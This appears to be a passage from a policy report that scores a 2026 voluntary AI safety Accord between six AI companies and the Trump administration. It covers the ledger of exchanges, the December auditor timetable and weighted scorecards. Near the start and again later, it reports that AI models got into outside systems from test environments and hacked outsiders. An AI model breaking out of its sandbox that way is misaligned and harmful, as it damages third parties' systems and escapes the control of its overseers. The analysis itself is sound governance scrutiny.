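Both sides had reasons to be seen acting on safety in September. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The midterm elections were five weeks away, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*).

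The ledger includes later exchanges, such as the work of a White House task force that adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

| When | Who gave what to whom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump | Document (election filings) |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies gave the administration a signed promise of controls and audits | Document |
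| 29 September | Executives stood behind Trump while he took questions for about half an hour | Public event (The Straits Times) |
| 29 September | Google, Meta and SpaceX sponsored the launch of a government AI service | Event programme (The Straits Times); sums blank |
| 29 September | Trump gave the companies his signature and praised their "self-policing" | Document and public event (Basu) |
| 29 September | Trump repeated his support for building data centres rapidly | Public event (The Straits Times) |
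| 29 September | Trump promised communities "massive contributions" from the companies | Public event (The Straits Times); sums blank |
| 15 October | The task force promised to consult frontier developers during its work | Press report of an official announcement (Gold) |
| 3 December | The companies gave the task force dates for carrying out the Accord | White House statement |
| Any date | A promise by the administration not to regulate | Blank |
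| Any date | Money that the companies paid to communities because of the Accord | Blank |
| Any date | A fault that an auditor found under the Accord and the company fixed | Blank |

The Brockmans' gift was personal, and it went to a political committee about a year before the Accord. It is relevant because Brockman signed for OpenAI, but it wasn't a payment for anything in the Accord.

Anthropic probably gained the most legitimacy, since it had the most to recover after its break with the Pentagon. That dispute also makes it harder to tell how voluntary Anthropic's signature was, because refusing a president who had already punished the company would have been risky.

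### Was there a bargain?

There is little evidence that the accord was a trade in which the companies gave Trump a safety announcement before an election and he gave them data centres and freedom from regulation. He may have given them only his signature and some compliments on the day of the meeting. Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, wrote that Trump "reiterated" his support for data centres, so the companies already had it. He had also resisted new safety rules before the meeting.

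The claim that senators blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews on the same day needs checking, because Basu, Mascellino and Reuters don't mention it in their accounts. The Congressional Record would show whether it happened and who objected. Until someone checks the Record, the assessment should leave the claim out or label it "unconfirmed".

Even a confirmed block would prove little by itself. If the bill's sponsor asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a single senator could have stopped it, and the sponsor might have chosen that day because of the White House meeting. The evidence of a link would be stronger if a senator cited the Accord as a reason to object, or if a signatory's lobbyists asked for the objection. The companies' lobbying reports for July to September are a good place to start, because such reports name the bills that lobbyists worked on.

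The three-part test for capture doesn't support the accusation yet either, because nobody has shown that a rule became weaker. The Accord could still shape later rules through agenda-setting. If Congress eventually drafts a law, the companies' four layers are an obvious starting point, and a bill based on them would suit the companies even if no lobbyist asked for changes.

### The case for the Accord and the case against

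Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei was more cautious, telling reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Basu reports both remarks and sums up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

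Wheeler is right about the text. Six companies could write six different standards, and each could pass an audit against its own. One reason to worry about this is that the chemical industry's outside audits had no clear effect on emissions or accidents. Auditors under the Accord would have much the same job, checking that a system works as the company designed it.

However, companies have their own reasons to keep the promise to stop models from hacking other people's systems, since a break-in can bring lawsuits and frighten customers. Voluntary programmes seem to work best against accidents that cost the company money, so this part of the Accord has a fair chance of succeeding even without penalties.

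An outside audit may also be new for some of the six. Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded evaluators, so an auditor with a continuing view of the company's controls would probably be a bigger change for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Google, Meta and Nvidia had, however, already promised outside testing in the White House commitments of 2023, which SpaceX's xAI did not sign.

Amodei's description is fair only if something follows. For two months, hardly anything visible did.

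### The dates added in December

On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on a timetable. Its official name is the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei before the break with Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

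| By the end of | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| January 2027 | Have minimum standards ready for these controls |
| January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check whether it is complying |

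In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Both deadlines fall on the same day, so directors who meet on time will probably be able to confirm that the standards exist, but not that they work.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty for missing any of the dates.

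The timetable is still an improvement. Before 3 December it was almost impossible to catch a company breaking the Accord, because a company that had done nothing could say it was about to start. From 1 January, a company without an auditor will have broken its word. The companies also have to announce the roadmap, the only item that clearly requires them to tell the public something.

In the same statement, the companies joined officials in repeating the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This was a favour to the administration, and perhaps to the companies too. The view may well be correct, but the companies that made the discoveries have an interest in keeping people calm about them, so their endorsement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

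### The scorecard

The scores below run from 0 to 5. This assessment uses the weights from the invented labour ministry example, to avoid suspicion that they were chosen to suit this case.

| Criterion | Weight | September | December | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable result | 4 | 1 | 2 | Dates for steps such as hiring, but no target for fewer incidents |
| Additionality | 4 | 2 | 2 | Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators; audits may be new for others |
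| Disclosure | 3 | 2 | 2 | The text is public; the talks were private and audit findings can stay secret |
| Enforceable obligations | 3 | 0 | 1 | No penalties, but a missed date is now easy to prove |
| Retained independence | 3 | 3 | 3 | The government gave up no powers; Trump favours self-policing |
| Participation | 1 | 1 | 1 | Six rivals took part; no sign of affected people or smaller firms |
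| Exit cost | 2 | 5 | 5 | No public service depends on the Accord |
| **Total out of 100** | | **38** | **45** | |

The score for enforceable obligations rose because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. A promise to hire an auditor by a set date would be easier to use in such a case than a promise of "robust" controls. A suit is only a possibility, and the agency may be reluctant to bring one under a president who wants companies to police themselves.

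The score for independence is the most debatable. The administration can still regulate all six companies, and it showed in June that it was willing to use export controls against Anthropic. But it has presented self-policing as its own achievement, so it will find it embarrassing to admit that self-policing has failed. Someone who gives that more weight could reasonably score independence at 2.

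The five tests for safety commitments give a similar picture.

| Test | September | December | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 1 | 3 | Hiring an auditor is a clear act; the content of the standards is not |
| Verifiable by outsiders | 1 | 2 | Outsiders can see whether an auditor exists, but not what it finds |
| Costly, especially for a careless company | 1 | 1 | A careless company can write easy standards for itself |
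| Enforceable | 0 | 1 | The board can act on problems; no outside body clearly can |
| Survived commercial pressure | Untested | Untested | No company has yet had to choose between the Accord and a product launch |

The December timetable improved the Accord least on the cost test. An auditor's fee is trivial for companies of this size, and it is about the same for a careless developer as for a careful one. The audit would become a costly signal only if bad findings reached customers, because careless companies would then have more to lose than careful ones.

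The Accord scores at least 2 for disclosure and for independence, so it meets the two minimums that apply to every alliance. It doesn't need to meet the minimum for enforceable obligations because, on present evidence, the companies haven't received anything through it that the public can't easily take back. If documents later showed that permits or public land for data centres were part of the exchange, the Accord would fail.

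The Accord scores 45, well short of the pass mark of 60 used in the earlier example. Ten of those points are for being easy to leave, and it is easy to leave mainly because it contains so little. On balance, it is somewhat better than no agreement and much worse than a law with the same four layers, published standards and penalties. A legislator can welcome it and keep drafting the law. The judgement about enforcement is fairly secure because it depends on the Accord's text, but the score for additionality is closer to a guess.

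### What to look for after each date

| After | Would raise the verdict | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company names its auditor and publishes what the auditor may examine | A company says nothing, or hires a firm that depends on it for other business |
| 31 January 2027 | The standards are public, and specific enough for a model to fail them | The standards are old policies with a new title, or the board committee hasn't met |
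| About 12 February 2027 | The task force recommends turning the four layers into law | It cites the Accord as a reason not to have a law |
| Mid-2027 | An auditor finds a serious fault, and the company explains what it changed | No findings appear, or a model hacks an outsider and nobody explains why the controls failed |

The February date comes from Gold, who reports that the task force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter. It has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. An assessor should check whether any council members work for the signatories or own shares in them.

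Anthropic and OpenAI could probably meet the December deadline by pointing to the evaluators they already have, so their compliance wouldn't show that the Accord had changed anything. The other four companies' responses would be better evidence of its effect.

Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, and neither signed the Accord. If both hire outside auditors by the middle of 2027 anyway, the Accord probably added little. If neither does while all six signatories do, it probably added something. The comparison is crude because it involves only eight companies, and the two outsiders may copy the signatories to avoid looking careless.

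The scorecard shows how much each observation would change the Accord's total. If two companies missed the December deadline and the White House ignored it, the scores for a measurable result and enforceable obligations would each fall by one, and the total would return to 38. If all six companies published demanding standards and their auditors' terms, disclosure might rise to 4 and the measurable result to 3, for a total of 55. To pass, the Accord would still need a penalty. Raising the score for enforceable obligations from 1 to 3 would bring the total to 61.

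If the companies publish nothing by the end of January, the disclosure score should fall to 1. The Accord would then miss a required minimum, whatever its total score.

### How other readers would score it

The weights reflect one view of the public interest, and a reader with another view can change them. A reader who judges an alliance mainly by its results would give most weight to the measurable result and additionality. One who cares most about fair process would favour disclosure and participation. One who accepts Boot's civic account would favour independence and enforceable obligations, because these protect the public's power to correct mistakes.

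| Main concern | Weights, in the order of the scorecard | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (as above) | 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 1, 2 | 38 | 45 |
| Results | 6, 6, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 36 | 44 |
| Fair process | 1, 1, 6, 2, 3, 6, 1 | 35 | 38 |
| Civic | 1, 1, 4, 6, 6, 1, 1 | 35 | 42 |

The choice hardly matters here, because five of the seven December scores are 2 or lower. To reach 60 with the mixed weights, a reader would have to raise the weight of exit cost from 10% to about 35%, which seems hard to justify.

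Disagreements about what AI will do can change the result further. A reader who thinks that fast American progress does the most good, and that mandatory reviews would slow it, would compare the Accord with a strict law rather than with no agreement. They might drop enforceable obligations from the list, since they see flexibility as an advantage, and raise additionality to 4 because the Accord helps to prevent that law. The December total would then be 59, just short of passing. But this reader would have to show that a strict law was likely without the Accord, which is difficult because the president who would have to sign it already opposed one.

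A reader who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone would instead score the Accord lower. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes Amodei telling reporters that by working with Trump "we can win safely", but none of the four layers requires anyone to stop training a model. A company could find that its model was dangerous, report this correctly to its board and keep training while looking for a fix. This reader would probably score the measurable result at 0, which lowers the total to 37. They might also think that the Accord does harm if it persuades voters that somebody has dealt with the problem.
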